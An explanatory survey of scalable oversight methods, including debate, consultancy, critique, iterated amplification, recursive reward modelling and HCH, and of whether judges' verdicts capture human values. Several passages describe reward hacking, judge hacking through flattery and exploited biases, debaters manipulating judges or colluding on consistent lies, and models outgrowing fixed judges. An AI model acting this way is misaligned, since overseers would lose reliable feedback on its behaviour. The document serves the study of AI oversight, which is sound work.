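# Learning human values from debate and recursive oversight: what judges' verdicts can and cannot teach an AI

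## How debate and recursive oversight turn a judge's verdict into a training signal

Debate and recursive oversight are methods for training AI systems on human judgement when the work is too hard for a person to assess alone. Both rely on a judge, who is a person or a weaker AI model standing in for one. In debate, two AI models argue in front of the judge, who decides which of them won. In recursive oversight, AI models help the judge with small parts of a hard problem, so that the judge can answer or assess the whole. In both methods, the judge's decision, called the verdict, becomes the signal that trains the model.

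The main proposals all date from 2018. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei) set out the debate game, and *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei) proposed iterated amplification. Both came from OpenAI. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, mostly at DeepMind) then proposed recursive reward modelling.

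All of these proposals aim to get an AI system to do what people want without anyone having to write it down. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), a paper that explains debate to readers outside computer science, roughly defines human values as whatever causes people to choose one option over another, after correction by reflection. Nobody has a set of rules that captures these values, so the plan is to ask people many questions and let a model learn from their answers.

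### Learning from ratings

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed how to do this with modern neural networks. They trained simulated robots and Atari-playing agents in a loop. The policy, the model that acts, generates behaviour. A person watches two clips of it, each a second or two long, and picks the better one. A second network, the reward model, adjusts its scores until they predict the person's picks. The policy then learns to do whatever the reward model scores highly, using reinforcement learning (trial and error guided by a numerical reward).

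The step from picks to scores uses an old statistical formula, the Bradley–Terry model. With holiday destinations in place of video clips, it reads:

P(person picks Bali over Alaska) = exp(r(Bali)) / (exp(r(Bali)) + exp(r(Alaska)))

Here r is the reward model's score. If Bali scores 2 and Alaska scores 1, the formula predicts that the person picks Bali about 73% of the time. If the person picks Alaska, training raises Alaska's score relative to Bali's. Only the difference between scores matters, as with Elo ratings in chess.

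The reward model is meant to save human time. In these experiments, people gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions, and each task needed between half an hour and five hours of human work. About an hour was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, which is easy to recognise but hard to specify. In every later proposal, a person likewise judges only a sample, and a model predicts that person's judgments of the rest.

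Developers later applied the same loop to language models under the name reinforcement learning from human feedback. A newer variant replaces the human rater with an AI model. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) describes both as the standard way to train models on work that no program can check, such as creative writing or experimental design. According to the paper, human ratings are expensive, and developers usually collect them before training, so the ratings describe an older model's behaviour. AI raters are cheap but easy to fool.

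### When the rater cannot assess the work

To allow for human error, the 2017 system assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time. This accounts for slips of attention but not for a mistake that most raters share, because the reward model learns a shared mistake as if it were a preference.

*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* lists reasons to expect such mistakes. People have biases and lack relevant knowledge. Deciding whether an injury amounts to malpractice, for example, requires knowledge of both medicine and law. Some questions, such as how to design the best transit system, also take more thinking than a rater can do. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) point out in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* that if raters cannot tell true outputs from false ones, training on their ratings produces models that merely sound truthful.

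Training on a judge's verdicts can go wrong in two ways that need different repairs. First, the reward model may predict the person's judgments badly. Leike and colleagues show an Atari agent training against a frozen reward model, where the predicted score climbs while the real game score collapses. Fresh ratings can fix this, since a person watching the screen can see that the agent is playing badly. Second, the judge may be wrong. When the person would also give the bad output a high rating, asking again only produces another wrong verdict. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, call it judge hacking when AI systems learn to exploit a judge's biases in this way.

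The same thing happens with AI judges. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) describe reward hacking, in which a model in training learns to produce more of whatever triggers systematic errors in its reward, including flattery and bragging. The problem gets worse when the judge is weaker than the model it judges, which is the case that matters for supervising advanced systems.

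*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) defines scalable oversight as the problem of giving AI systems accurate feedback in training when human judges have limited skill and time. The protocols that follow all address this problem based on roughly the same assumption, that a judge who cannot assess an answer without help may still be able to assess a small piece of it or an argument about it.

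### Debate

In the debate game of Irving and colleagues, two agents see a question and each states an answer, possibly the same one. The agents then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit. The judge reads the question, the answers and the statements, then picks a winner, following an instruction such as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." The game is zero-sum, so one agent's win is the other's loss, and each agent trains to maximise its chance of winning. Both agents can be copies of one network playing against itself, as in the programs that mastered Go.

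*AI safety via debate* uses the running example "Where should I go on vacation?" Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. A judge who stopped there would choose Bob, because Bali sounds warmer. Alice then objects that the judge's passport will not arrive in time, which makes Alaska look right. Bob replies that expedited passport service takes only two weeks, so Bali wins unless Alice has something to add.

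*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* adds a second way the argument might have gone, through the weather. Taken together, the two versions contain quite different kinds of statement:

| Statement | Kind of claim | Effect on the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Bali, instead of Alaska | An option that appeals to a known liking for warmth | Gives the judge something to compare |
| The passport will not arrive in time | Fact | Supplies missing information |
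| Expedited service takes two weeks | Fact | Supplies more information and cancels the objection |
| Bali is way too hot | Part fact, part preference | Raises a trade-off the judge had not faced |
| You prefer too hot to too cold | Preference | Clarifies, or changes, what the judge wants |
| Alaska is pleasantly warm in summer | Fact | True, but invites a bad inference |
| It is January | Fact the judge already knows | Exposes the error in that inference |

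The passport lines supply facts. The judge had always wanted a trip that was possible, but did not know which trips were. The January line corrects a piece of reasoning without adding new information, by showing that a true statement about Alaskan summers is irrelevant to a trip taken now.

The line about heat and cold is different. A person who picks Bali over Alaska shows that they like warmth, but not whether they think a holiday that is too hot is worse than one that is too cold. That preference becomes relevant only because somebody objected to the heat. The judge also hears it asserted by a debater with a stake in the outcome, and cannot check it in a reference book. The judge may recognise it as true, or may adopt it on the spot because it sounds plausible. The training signal is the same in both cases (Bali wins), which is one reason it is hard to say whether a verdict expresses a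 person's values.

The debate leaves out most of what matters to a holiday, such as Bali's beaches and the cost of the flight. Irving and colleagues intend this. All the possible arguments and replies form a huge tree, and one debate follows a single path through it. If both debaters are strong, each will choose its best line of argument, so the result on that path is evidence about the whole tree. A debater who abandons that line loses. If Alice answers the case for Bali by switching to Hawaii, she has conceded that Bali beats Alaska. The debate ends when one side sees no further statement that would change the judge's mind and resigns, not when the judge feels certain. This judge could have felt certain after hearing "Bali", and again after hearing about the passport.

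Some questions have no answer that the debaters can defend. Alice could argue that Bali and Alaska are too dissimilar to rank with confidence, and the judge should reward her if she makes that case. Bob can beat her by showing that Bali has an advantage that no incomparable advantage of Alaska offsets. But if the judge accepts claims of ignorance too easily, the debaters will always claim ignorance.

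Debate training is mainly meant to teach the model to give a good first answer. After training, the debate need not run at all. When a user asks where to go, the model answers "Bali" because that answer tends to survive objections. Irving and colleagues base the scheme on one central claim, that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. Whether this claim holds for real judges is a separate question, as is what mathematicians can prove about perfect play.

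Experimenters usually require one debater to defend an answer they think is wrong, which the original game does not. Michael and colleagues assigned one debater the correct answer and the other an incorrect one, on questions about short stories that only the debaters could read. The judge stated an initial probability, the debaters wrote opening statements without seeing each other's, and then everyone took turns until the judge chose to stop. Debaters could write 750 characters a turn, including up to 250 of verified quotation from the story.

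Their scoring gives each debater the base-2 logarithm of the probability that the judge finally assigns to that debater's answer. If the judge ends at 75% for one side, that side scores −0.42 and the other scores −2. The judge's own score is the logarithm of the probability placed on the correct answer, minus 0.05 for each extra round. This rewards the judge for being honest about uncertainty and for stopping when more debate would add little. Calculating the judge's score requires ground truth, an independently known correct answer. The questions about short stories have one, but the vacation question doesn't, so nobody could tell the judge afterwards how well they had judged.

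Bowman's (2023) talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness* adds a condition to pure win-or-lose debate. Debaters should back factual claims with evidence the judge can inspect, and the judge should stay at 50–50 if neither side has made a complete case, even if one argued much better. The most recent human experiments, by Carro and colleagues, keep the assigned sides but give each debater three turns of at most 100 words. They also ask judges for an answer and a confidence level before and after the debate, to detect changes of mind.

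### Consultancy

Michael and colleagues devised consultancy, a version of debate with only one debater, to measure how much the opponent contributes. The consultant argues for one of two answers, chosen by coin flip, so the assigned answer is right half the time. The judge sees both answers but hears a case for only one, and may ask questions. The consultant does well when the judge ends up confident in the assigned answer. Michael and colleagues doubled the consultant's length limits to match the total amount of argument in a debate.

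Suppose the consultant is arguing for Bali. The judge will hear about the beaches and the warm January, but the consultant has every reason not to mention the passport, so it comes up only if the judge thinks to ask. No one will say that Bali is too hot, so the judge never has to decide between too hot and too cold. Bowman says that a judge who works with a consultant has to do far more of the legwork.

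Michael and colleagues describe consultancy as a worst-case version of learning from human feedback. In both, a person hears from a single unreliable expert whose claims they cannot check. Ordinary training might produce a misleading model by accident, whereas consultancy deliberately calls for misleading advice half the time. This makes consultancy a harsh and perhaps unfair baseline, because a model trained on ordinary feedback may well be right more than half the time. Elasky and colleagues therefore use open consultancy, in which the model chooses its own answer and defends it. The significance of a finding that debate beats consultancy depends a good deal on which version the study used.

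An opponent might help the judge by providing a second set of arguments or by rebutting the first. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) separates these effects with double consultancy, where the judge reads arguments from two consultants, one for each answer, who never respond to each other. In the traveller's case, the consultant for Alaska might mention that no passport is needed, but nobody replies that expedited service solves the problem. Any difference in results between double consultancy and debate measures the value of the rebuttals.

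### Answer and critique

In a third arrangement, the two speakers have different roles. One model answers, another (the critic) looks for faults, and the judge decides whether to accept the answer. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, built an early version at OpenAI, mainly for summaries of short texts. They reasoned that checking a flaw someone has pointed out is easier than finding it. A person who would have missed a bug in a program can often confirm it once they know where to look.

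In their set-up, the critic learned by imitating critiques that people had written, not by training on a reward. The same model also learned to answer questions, say whether an answer contains a flaw, say whether a critique is valid, and rewrite an answer in light of a critique. Because one model learned all these tasks together, the critic should in principle be able to recognise any mistake that the answerer could. On the vacation question, the answer might be "Bali", the critique that the passport will not arrive in time, and the revised answer "Bali, with expedited passport service".

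Kenton and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, trained a single model to play both answerer and critic, with different instructions for each role. The answerer writes a solution, the critic writes an objection, and a weaker AI judge, which stays fixed during training, votes eight times on whether the answer is correct. The answerer's reward is r, the fraction of votes in its favour, and the critic's is 1 − r. If six of the eight votes favour the answerer, it receives 0.75 and the critic receives 0.25.

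In the shortest version of this game, the critic raises the passport problem and the judge votes before the answerer can mention the two-week passport service. The answerer therefore has to learn to address the objection in its opening answer. A longer version gives it a rebuttal. In both versions, the judge compares Bali with Alaska only if the critic brings Alaska up. The judge decides whether one answer is good enough, so a model learns less about the judge's preferences than it would from a choice between two places.

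Under the 1 − r rule, a critic who honestly confirms a good answer gets almost no reward, so the reward always favours objecting, whatever the critic's instructions. Elasky and colleagues avoid this in their proposer–critic format, where the critic first decides whether to agree or disagree with the answer, and both speakers can win or both can lose. This makes the critic less of an advocate and more of an independent checker, but the proposer is no longer guaranteed an opponent.

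### Iterated amplification

The recursive schemes use division of labour instead of a contest. In iterated amplification, a person breaks a question that is too hard to answer alone into sub-questions, copies of the current model answer those, and the person combines the results. In *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, Hubinger (2020) explains that amplification is a person answering a question with access to a model, and that the model is then trained to imitate that person-plus-model team.

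For the vacation question, the person might ask which places are warm in January, what each trip would cost, and whether a passport can arrive before the departure date. If a copy of the model cannot answer the passport question directly, it would do better with smaller questions, such as how long expedited service takes. After reading the replies, the person chooses Bali. The system records every sub-question, every reply and the final answer.

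During training, one model learns to predict which sub-questions the person asks and how they combine the replies. This model works with copies of the main model to answer many questions, and the main model learns to produce those answers in one step. At first the main model's replies are random and the person does all the work. Once it can answer simple questions, the person can use its help to answer slightly harder ones, which the model then learns to answer too. Christiano and colleagues expect that, if all goes well, the main model's answers will approximate those of an exponentially large team of copies of the person. If each question is split into three sub-questions, ten rounds of splitting produce 59,049 questions in the last round, far more than anybody could answer by hand.

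Nobody wins or earns a reward here. The judge's preferences enter when the person combines the sub-answers and has to decide, for example, how much extra a warm beach is worth or whether a tight passport deadline is an acceptable risk. Christiano and colleagues make the same point about their own example, a comparison of two transit plans. They say that weighing benefits against costs and risks takes value judgements, which they hope the model learns at the same time as the facts.

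Amplification has no opponent, so if the person does not think of the passport, or of the choice between too hot and too cold, no one else has an incentive to raise it. Irving and colleagues point out that debate can work even when the useful sub-question is too hard for a human to come up with, because a debater looks for it. They also note that amplification can need more depth. If the judge can compare any two destinations, debate needs only two opening answers, because a debater who names anything but the best place loses to an opponent who names a better one. Amplification has to run something like a knockout tournament, so 1,024 destinations need ten levels of comparison. They suggest a hybrid that trains the questioner as an adversary, which removes this difference.

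### Recursive reward modelling

Recursive reward modelling starts with ordinary learning from ratings. A person rates simple work, a reward model learns to predict the ratings, and a first agent trains on those predictions. That agent then helps the person rate a second agent's work on a harder task, the second helps with a third, and so on. Leike and colleagues use the example of an agent that writes fantasy novels. Rating a whole novel takes days, so helper agents summarise the plot, check the grammar and assess the flow of the prose, and the person uses their reports to rate the book.

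A travel agent of this kind might plan an entire trip. One helper model checks passport and visa deadlines, another adds up the costs, and another reports the January weather. Each helper was trained on ratings that a person could give unaided. The judge reads the plan and the helpers' reports, then rates the plan. A reward model trained on such ratings supplies the planner's reward, so the planner should learn to produce plans the judge would approve of after proper checking. Amplification trains a model to copy the assisted person's conclusions, whereas here the planner can find a plan the person could never have written, as long as the assisted person would rate it highly.

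The scheme assumes that judging work is easier than producing it. Leike and colleagues concede that this fails for questions with very few possible answers, such as yes-or-no questions. "Alaska or Bali?" is nearly such a question, and assessing a bare answer to it takes as much knowledge as giving one. They argue that the assumption holds if the user also asks for an explanation, since an explanation is usually easier to check than to produce.

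The helpers also have to cover everything that matters. If no helper checks for jet lag, the planner can handle it badly without penalty. Leike and colleagues propose having one agent break the assessment into parts and another act as a critic, pointing out what is missing. They leave open whether a helper's small mistakes grow into larger ones further up the chain. Tests of recursive schemes have so far only partly addressed this question.

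### Where most of the verdicts come from

A person cannot judge every debate that a training run needs, so Irving and colleagues have a reward model judge most of them after training it on debates that people judged. Amplification similarly uses a model in place of the person. Kenton and colleagues use no human judges.

The predictor then only has to predict which debater a person would favour after reading the exchange, not whether Bali is the better holiday. If judging is easier than debating, a weaker model with less data should be able to do this. Developers can test it by showing the same debate to the predictor and to a person and comparing their verdicts. But besides misleading people, a debater can now also win with statements that persuade only the predictor, in debates that no person reads. For example, "You prefer too hot to too cold" might always win with a predictor trained mostly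 on verdicts from judges who like the heat, even when the traveller cannot stand it.

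## Why a verdict after argument might express a person's values, and why it might not

Training on verdicts makes sense only if judges' answers reflect their values better after they hear the arguments than before. Geoffrey Irving, first author of the 2018 debate paper, and the philosopher Amanda Askell argue that they do in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*. They suspect that people answer "Do you prefer A or B?" less accurately than "Do you prefer A or B in light of argument S?"

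With its unstated steps written out, their case looks roughly like this:

1. On a question of value, there is an answer that a person would give if they knew the relevant facts, had time to think and could see past their own biases. This is their considered judgement.
2. The answer they give straight away is often a different one, because people answer hastily, inconsistently and with biases they do not notice.
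3. The same person does better at a simple comparison between two answers, once they have heard the best case for each and the best objections to it.
4. Two evenly matched debaters who both want to win will bring up those arguments.
5. So the verdict at the end of a debate approximates the person's considered judgement.

Decades of psychology research support the claim about hasty answers. *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment* (Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal et al., 2026) lists some of the known distortions. An irrelevant third option can change which of two others people prefer, an arbitrary number can pull people's estimates towards it, and people often stop looking once they find something good enough. Irving and Askell give an example with moral content, a study in which Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered real job advertisements with about 5,000 résumés, randomly giving them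 white-sounding or African American-sounding names. The name alone changed how often employers replied.

Irving and Askell suggest repeating something like this as a debate. A debater who argued against a candidate because of their name would sound openly racist, and at least some judges would recoil. Nobody knows whether a given candidate deserves the job, but most people agree that the name should not matter, so the experiment would have a partial ground truth. It would also test the theory's assumption that people drop a bias once they see it at work.

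It is uncertain whether argument brings a judge's verdict closer to the judge's values. Irving and Askell think debate amplifies the judge's existing tendencies. A judge who is biased but willing to adjust ends up less biased, while a judge who enjoys having a prejudice confirmed gives both debaters a reason to appeal to it. Irving and Askell guess that debate works above some threshold of judging ability and fails below it, but they admit that this is only intuition. The threshold might differ from question to question, and they do not know whether people are above it. In 2018, Irving and colleagues wrote that somebody could accept that debate works for telling cats from dogs in photographs and still doubt that it would talk anyone out of a mistaken moral sentiment.

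They also saw a problem with following a single line of argument. If the considerations on each side simply add up, one debater can state a total and the other can challenge any item in it. It is unclear whether this works when considerations combine in some other way, as moral considerations often do. For example, many people think that a promise rules out some of the reasons on the other side, as well as adding weight to its own side.

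### Considered judgement and HCH

Irving and Askell aim for what they call reflective equilibrium, the answer a person would give with all the knowledge in the world, unlimited time and somebody to point out their biases. This is looser than the usual philosophical sense, which follows John Rawls and refers to a state in which a person has adjusted their general principles and their judgements about particular cases until the two fit together. Irving and Askell say they believe such an answer exists, but they later call it unclear whether the concept is well defined for real people. They cite the economist Robert Sugden, who denies that each of us has a perfectly rational inner agent whose choices are distorted by a faulty psychology. If Sugden is right, removing a person's errors might leave one answer, several answers or no definite answer.

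Paul Christiano, who co-wrote both the debate paper and the amplification paper, tried to make the target more precise with a thought experiment called HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH". A person has a question to answer and a machine that will answer any sub-question. The machine answers exactly as the same person would if they had the same machine. So the person consults copies of themselves, who consult further copies, without limit. As a recursion:

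HCH₀(q) = the person's unaided answer to q

HCHₙ₊₁(q) = the person's answer to q when they can put sub-questions to HCHₙ

HCH is whatever these answers approach as n grows, assuming they approach anything. Iterated amplification is an attempt to train a model towards it.

Suppose Ruth promised her dying brother that she would spend £20,000 of his savings on a stone memorial in the village where they grew up. The money is now legally hers, and she learns that a clinic could use it to save several children from malaria. Should she keep the promise? In HCH, Ruth could ask one copy of herself what her brother had meant by the memorial, another how reliable the clinic's figures are, and another whether he ever changed his mind about such things. If Ruth and every copy work for an hour each, and each asks ten sub-questions down through six levels of copies, the total is 1,111,111 hours, or about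 127 years of nonstop thinking.

HCH is attractive because it doesn't require anyone to imagine Ruth after 127 years of moral philosophy, when she might have become someone whose opinions the present Ruth has no reason to trust. Each copy is recognisably Ruth on an ordinary afternoon. But the copies share her blind spots. If it never occurs to Ruth to ask what her brother's widow wants, it may not occur to a million copies either. No copy visits the clinic or lives for a year with having broken a promise, though some people find out what they think about promises that way.

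*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), which Irving co-wrote, points out that current protocols assume one person can give a clear and correct judgement on each sub-task. Its example is from AI safety research, where a judge has to decide how relevant one experiment is to whether a new AI agent is scheming. Experts are likely to keep disagreeing about some questions like that. Splitting up the work still helps as long as each piece is easier than the whole, but the paper leaves open how often this holds. In Ruth's case, one piece is how much a promise to a dead person weighs, which is about as hard as the question she started with.

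### Does the exchange create the preference it reports?

Ruth may have had no view about promises to the dead until a debater brought them up. Similarly, the traveller in the holiday debate may have had no preference between too hot and too cold until a debater said, "You prefer too hot to too cold". In both cases, the verdict might record something the debate produced rather than something the person already valued.

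The worry grows when many people use such systems. Voudouris and colleagues describe human values as hidden, dependent on context and changing over time, and ask how conversation with AI systems will change those values. If people form their moral opinions with the help of AI advisers, and developers train the next advisers on those people's verdicts, the advisers and the people could come to agree perfectly, with no record of which of them had changed.

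A defender can reply that people often form preferences by talking with friends, and we don't usually call those preferences fake. Ruth has to decide somehow. Irving and Askell also note that any alignment scheme is both a training algorithm and a proposed definition of what it means to be aligned. If considered judgement is simply the verdict that a good debate produces, then there was no earlier preference for the debate to distort.

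As it stands, though, this reply would also count whatever a skilled salesman leaves in a customer's head as the customer's considered judgement. Telling good persuasion from bad requires a test from outside the exchange. One option is to run the debate again with separately trained debaters. Ruth should reach the same preference each time if she already had it or if the reasons for it are strong. Another is to tell Ruth how the exchange worked, including what the debaters stood to gain, and ask whether she still stands by her verdict. Her verdict could pass both tests and still be wrong, for example because all the debaters had found the same trick. But there seems to be little reason to train on a preference that changes with the debaters, or that Ruth disowns when she learns where it came from.

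Irving himself doubts that the reasons people give always explain how they reached their conclusions. In an August 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that runs a podcast, he said that he sometimes arrives at an answer without spelling out any steps, then fills in the details as he talks, as if he had reasoned his way there. When he ducks under a branch on a hike, he remembers seeing the branch and then ducking, but he thinks he ducked by reflex and his brain constructed that sequence afterwards. If moral judgement works like this, the arguments that Ruth cites for her verdict may not be what caused it. Debate can still work in that case, because training uses only the verdict. But asking about arguments is then less likely to reveal the reasoning behind a preference, as Irving and Askell originally hoped it would.

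### Two orders, two verdicts

The same arguments can also lead to different verdicts depending on which comes first. Ruth's case illustrates this, though nobody has run it as an experiment. Two debaters get one statement each. The debater for the clinic says that Ruth would break a promise to meet a friend for lunch if she passed a drowning child on the way. The debater for the memorial says that her brother can no longer release her from her promise.

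If the clinic's debater speaks first, Ruth agrees at once that a child's life matters more than a promise. The point about her brother then sounds like a plea for an exception. Breaking this promise would be sadder than missing lunch, but her brother will not suffer from it and the children will suffer without the money, so she chooses the clinic.

If the debater for the memorial speaks first, Ruth agrees that a promise to the dead binds her in a special way, because nobody is left who could release her from it. When she then hears about the lunch, she notices that her friend, unlike her brother, could forgive her that same evening, and she chooses the memorial.

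Ruth learns the same things in both debates and makes no obvious mistake in either. She judges the next argument by whichever principle she accepted first. She has two reflective equilibria, in Rawls's sense, and the order of speaking determines which one she reaches.

Irving and colleagues proposed checking whether a debate has gone on long enough by asking the judge's opinion after each statement. If the opinion is still changing at the end, the debate is not working. Ruth passes this check both times, since she makes up her mind after one statement and sticks to it. So a settled opinion is no evidence that the order didn't matter.

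They did worry that speaking order might favour one of the debaters, and they offered three remedies:

- The debaters could make their statements simultaneously.
- The second speaker could get bonus points, as the second player does in Go.
- Each question could get two debates, with the order swapped, and the judge could say who did better overall.

Bonus points would even out the wins but wouldn't show what Ruth values. The swap is more informative, but Ruth would already know the arguments when she heard them the second time. Developers would have to use two similar judges, or show both transcripts to a reward model, which can judge each one without having seen the other. If the two verdicts differ, the accurate label is "undecided".

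A longer debate might do better than any of these. The clinic's debater, about to lose, could tell Ruth that she would have decided the other way if she had heard about the lunch first. This is true and useful, and a good judge should reward it. Ruth might then look for a reason that does not depend on what she heard first, such as what her brother would have said if he had known about the clinic. If that settles the matter, argument has brought her closer to a considered judgement, and if nothing settles it, she has learned that she does not have one yet.

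Experiments could measure how often real judges end up in each position. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), asks for similar experiments. It notes that oversight protocols depend on stability, meaning that a small change in the input should not drastically change the result, and that it may be impossible to prove stability for protocols that involve people.

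### Arguments that work too well

So far the debaters have said true and relevant things. Wei Dai, a computer scientist who has written about AI alignment for many years, worries about what happens when they find something more effective. Dai has argued that even an AI system that was sincerely trying to help could come up with moral arguments that are wrong but extremely persuasive. Dai calls the general difficulty "human safety problems". According to a passage under that heading, quoted in a comment on *What new psychology research could best promote AI safety*, many of the safety problems of AI systems probably have counterparts in people. A machine-learning system can behave well on familiar inputs and badly on strange ones, and perhaps a person's moral sense can too. Designers therefore should not assume that humans are safe and then try to prove that ever more powerful AI systems are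 safe when added to a team of humans. This criticism applies to HCH, because everything in it depends on the person being sound.

The standard reply to the worry about manipulation is that if Alice tries to manipulate the judge, Bob can win by pointing it out. Irving and colleagues add that a single short sentence is unlikely to be enough to manipulate a person, so the rules should keep statements short and give Bob time to object. They considered making the game less adversarial by rewarding both debaters when both seem honest, but decided this would be worse, because nobody has a definition of honesty to build into the reward and the debaters could collude on lies that sound consistent.

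In the 80,000 Hours interview, Irving illustrated the point with Robert Moses, the New York official who drafted state laws with clauses that quietly gave him more power. Legislators noticed only after they had passed the bills. If a second Robert Moses had been reading every draft for the other side, the trick would have stopped working.

The analogy works well for hidden facts. Anyone who looks at clause 14 can see the power grab in it. When the question is about values, a debater may have nothing comparable to point to as evidence of manipulation. Bob can tell Ruth that Alice is exploiting her grief, and Ruth can agree and still feel the pull of what Alice said. Alice can also accuse Bob of manipulation when he is making a fair point. If appeals to grief work better than warnings about them, both debaters will learn to make appeals to grief.

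Training makes this more likely over time. Irving says that a Go program trained against an opponent of fixed strength soon learns moves that beat only that opponent, and then loses badly to a strong one. A human judge's strength is also roughly fixed, while the debaters keep improving.

Some evidence from outside debate suggests that help can make people less independent. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected judgements from 416 people on 3,957 safety-related questions with known answers. In one condition, people saw up to three candidate answers from an AI model, each with a short rationale. On the questions that the model got wrong when it worked alone, committees of three were right 36.7% of the time without help and 20.6% of the time with it. On a dataset about alignment and values, when the model's top answer was wrong and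 another on the list was right, only 16% of those who picked from the list chose the right one, which is worse than chance. The comparison is observational, so the help may not be the whole cause, and nobody argued against the model's top answer. Still, showing people alternatives side by side with reasons is a large part of what debate is supposed to offer, and it did not prevent these errors.

### Whose considered judgement?

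The discussion so far has concerned one person. Irving and Askell wrote about a single individual because that case is already hard, and their definition of human values mentions differences between groups only in passing. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, objects that the usual description of alignment as making AI systems act on human intentions or values leaves the problem underdetermined, because it does not specify which humans. If Ruth judges the debates, the model learns Ruth's view of promises and may then apply it to people who hold a different one.

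Using more judges helps with some of this. Under Condorcet's jury theorem, a majority vote amplifies the individual judges' tendency to be right or wrong. If each judge is right 60% of the time and they err independently, a majority of eleven is right about 75% of the time. If each is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right about 25% of the time. Pooling verdicts therefore reduces scattered mistakes but reinforces those that most judges share. The theorem also assumes that there is a right answer. When eleven people disagree because they weigh loyalty and welfare differently, their majority verdict reflects which group is larger rather than measuring a shared value more accurately.

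Choosing better judges runs into the same problem. Irving and Askell hope to find "superjudges", like the superforecasters Philip Tetlock found among amateurs predicting world events. Forecasters can be scored once the outcome is known. For judges of value questions, Irving and Askell suggest comparing a judge's verdicts with those of other judges, or of people who had more time to think. A filter that rewards agreement with other judges would exclude thoughtful people from minorities along with careless people. Irving and Askell do warn that any such filter needs scrutiny for bias.

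The right answer sometimes varies between communities. Irving and Askell give the example of the trust game, in which one player hands money to another, who decides how much to return. The accepted answer may be at least half in one community and something else in another. A judge from the wrong community would give a sincere and considered verdict that was wrong for the people concerned.

In response, they say they expect disagreement to persist even at reflective equilibrium, and they would count an AI system as aligned if it recognises such disagreements and acts in a way that is reasonable whichever side is right. If it can't find such an action, it should wait and let people deliberate further. They admit that waiting doesn't help a driver whose brakes have failed, but they believe inaction is usually a safe fallback for long-term questions. This is persuasive for drastic and irreversible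 steps, but less so for everyday moral questions, where doing nothing is often what one side wanted. For example, if Ruth's adviser tells her to wait, the clinic receives nothing.

### How much human judgement has to carry

Irving has since co-written a broader diagnosis. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues (2026), in *AI alignment is a human problem*, argue that human judgements enter at every stage of alignment training, from choosing the data to auditing the finished system, and that researchers have paid strikingly little attention to their psychology. They name five bottlenecks:

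- People's judgements are biased and shift with the context.
- People hold different values and argue over them.
- Supervisors can pay attention to only so much, and get through only so many cases.
- They find it hard to think through what would have happened otherwise.
- They often know too little about a subject to check the work.

Debate is most promising when judges have limited attention, don't know the alternatives, or lack expertise. A short exchange takes less attention than a long report, an opponent has a strong incentive to describe the alternatives, and a layperson can sometimes follow a dispute between experts without being able to come up with the arguments. Debate may reduce or magnify bias, depending on the judge. When values are contested, it offers very little beyond clarifying what people disagree about.

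In their safety case, Buhl and colleagues explicitly list good human input as one of the conditions for debate to reward the right behaviour. Nothing outside human judgement can confirm that this condition holds. According to a comment on *Can we safely automate alignment research*, developers can eventually check capabilities research against something like revenue, but they can evaluate alignment only through human judgement, which may be faulty. Irving argued in August that when training goes wrong and produces a weak model, somebody eventually notices and fixes it, but developers may not get another chance after training a badly aligned superintelligent model.

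The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky draws a much bleaker conclusion from the same weakness. He argued in *AGI Ruin*, his 2022 list of reasons to expect disaster, that human raters make systematic errors, so a system that learned their ratings perfectly would learn the errors too. He also argued that perfectly maximising those ratings would kill the raters.

Irving does not defend human judgement as an accurate target. When the interviewer asked whether successful alignment research would let people specify a superintelligence's goals exactly, he said no, but he hopes they won't have to. If models that help to supervise their successors remove more errors than they add, a roughly good start would get better with each round, and the original judges would only have to be good enough to provide that start. If the errors grow instead, each round would take the model further from what people would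 have endorsed. Irving does not claim to know which will happen. He said of oversight that "none of the methods people are applying definitely work at scale." He also noted that today's models lose accuracy after only a couple of turns of adversarial exchange, so experiments with them reveal little about how judges would cope with debaters who could keep it up for hours.

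## What has been proved about when the honest debater wins

Nobody can yet build debaters who argue well for hours, but mathematicians can assume perfect debaters and work out who would win. They use computational complexity theory, the part of computer science that sorts problems by how much work they take to solve. With it, they can prove that a debater with the true answer has a way to win, and calculate how much work the debaters and the judge must do.

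### The judge as an oracle

The theory requires a mathematical stand-in for the judge. Irving and colleagues used an ordinary algorithm that reads a statement and outputs "true" or "false". Most later work uses a human oracle, an imaginary box that answers any simple yes-or-no question in a single step but that nobody can look inside.

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) gives the example of a researcher who wants to know whether caffeine improves learning in college students. The researcher plans to find the studies, drop any with clear methodological flaws, keep only randomised trials that lasted at least six weeks, and then run the statistics. In the theory, this plan is a program, and whether a study has a clear flaw is a question for the oracle. The correct result is defined as what the plan would produce if a person answered every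 such question. With thousands of studies, that would take thousands of human judgements, and the debate is meant to reach the same result with far fewer.

The debaters can consult the oracle too, but they do so by using their training to predict what a person would say. Only the judge's questions go to real people, so only those count towards the human effort required. In *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a less formal account of the same model, Brown-Cohen and Irving call supervision effective if it gives the models the same incentives that unlimited human judgement would.

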